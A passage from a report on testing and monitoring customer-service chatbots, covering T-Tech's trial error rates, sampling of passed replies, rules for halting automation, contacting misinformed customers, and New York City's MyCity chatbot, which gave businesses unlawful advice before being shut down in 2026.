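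T-Tech tracks repeat contacts separately for this reason. In its final trial, the new system closed 80.8% of conversations, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot, and the share of customers who wrote again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the new system's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's, so the rise in closed conversations came with better answers in this trial.

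Tracking repeat contacts misses some errors too. A passenger who is wrongly told that she has no right to a refund may never write again, so only someone who compares the reply she received with the rules can find the error.

### Monitoring after release

Employees who read only flagged replies never see the bad ones that the checker missed. In the workload example, 20 bad replies are among the 9,330 that the checker passed, or about one in 470. A daily random sample of 300 passed replies would contain fewer than one bad reply on average, but five weeks of samples would contain about 22, enough to estimate how many the checker misses and to see what they have in common. The airline can find serious errors sooner by sampling more heavily from conversations about refunds, but it would then need to correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

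T-Tech's assessors have to pass an exam on graded examples before their reviews count. In the trials, they read randomly chosen conversations without knowing which system had written the answers. An error goes into the final record if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. During the first 25 days after release, reviewers recorded errors of any grade in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%. In four full weeks of monitoring, the weekly average share of closed conversations stayed between 84% and 88%, and average satisfaction between 4.08 and 4.10. T-Tech could not have inferred the error rate from either measure.

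Complaints can reveal errors that a sample of replies misses, particularly if staff can flag complaints in which the customer cites the chatbot and attach its reply. The airline should treat changes to its documents as carefully as changes to the model. When it edits its fare page, it should update the expected answers to every test question that depends on that page and rerun those questions. If it rents its model, it should ask the supplier for notice of new versions, or run a fixed set of questions every day to detect a change.

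The airline also has to decide in advance when to switch the model off. T-Tech stops automating a type of request when quality measures for that type fall below set limits. Employees then go back to approving each important step while the team collects new examples and retrains the models. It is easier to decide quickly to stop automating one type of request than to close the whole service.

### Correcting customers who were misinformed

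Suppose an old help article leads the model to give the false 90-day deadline to five customers a day. An employee who reads a random 300 of the 10,000 daily replies has about a 14% chance each day of seeing one of the five. The employee would take a week on average to find the error, even if they recognised it the first time they saw it, and by then about 35 customers would have the wrong deadline.

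Fixing the article protects only future customers. To find the 35, the airline needs a record of each reply with the passages the model received, their versions and the actions the system took. It can then list every reply that drew on the old article and have a checker pick out those that mention a deadline. Searching for "90 days" would miss replies that say "three months". Nubank logs every use of a tool, hides sensitive details and limits how long it keeps the records. An airline would need to do the same.

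The airline should write first to people who can still avoid a loss, such as a passenger who plans to buy a full-price ticket tomorrow and claim the discount later. Someone who has already bought such a ticket may be owed money, as Moffatt was. Customers who were wrongly refused need a message too, although few will have complained.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. It wrongly told them that they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare cases. Any shop owner or landlord might ask about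 these things, so a modest set of test questions should have caught the errors before launch.

City officials knew of the risk. At a panel that month, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

In *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the city had kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The website now described it as a beta product and warned users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions it would accept.

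In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. This was about 22 months after the first articles. Neither of The Markup's two reports mentions any attempt to contact business owners who had received unlawful advice.

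A city law passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that city agencies use and to set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found $1.4 million in the budget for six employees but no sign that the office existed.
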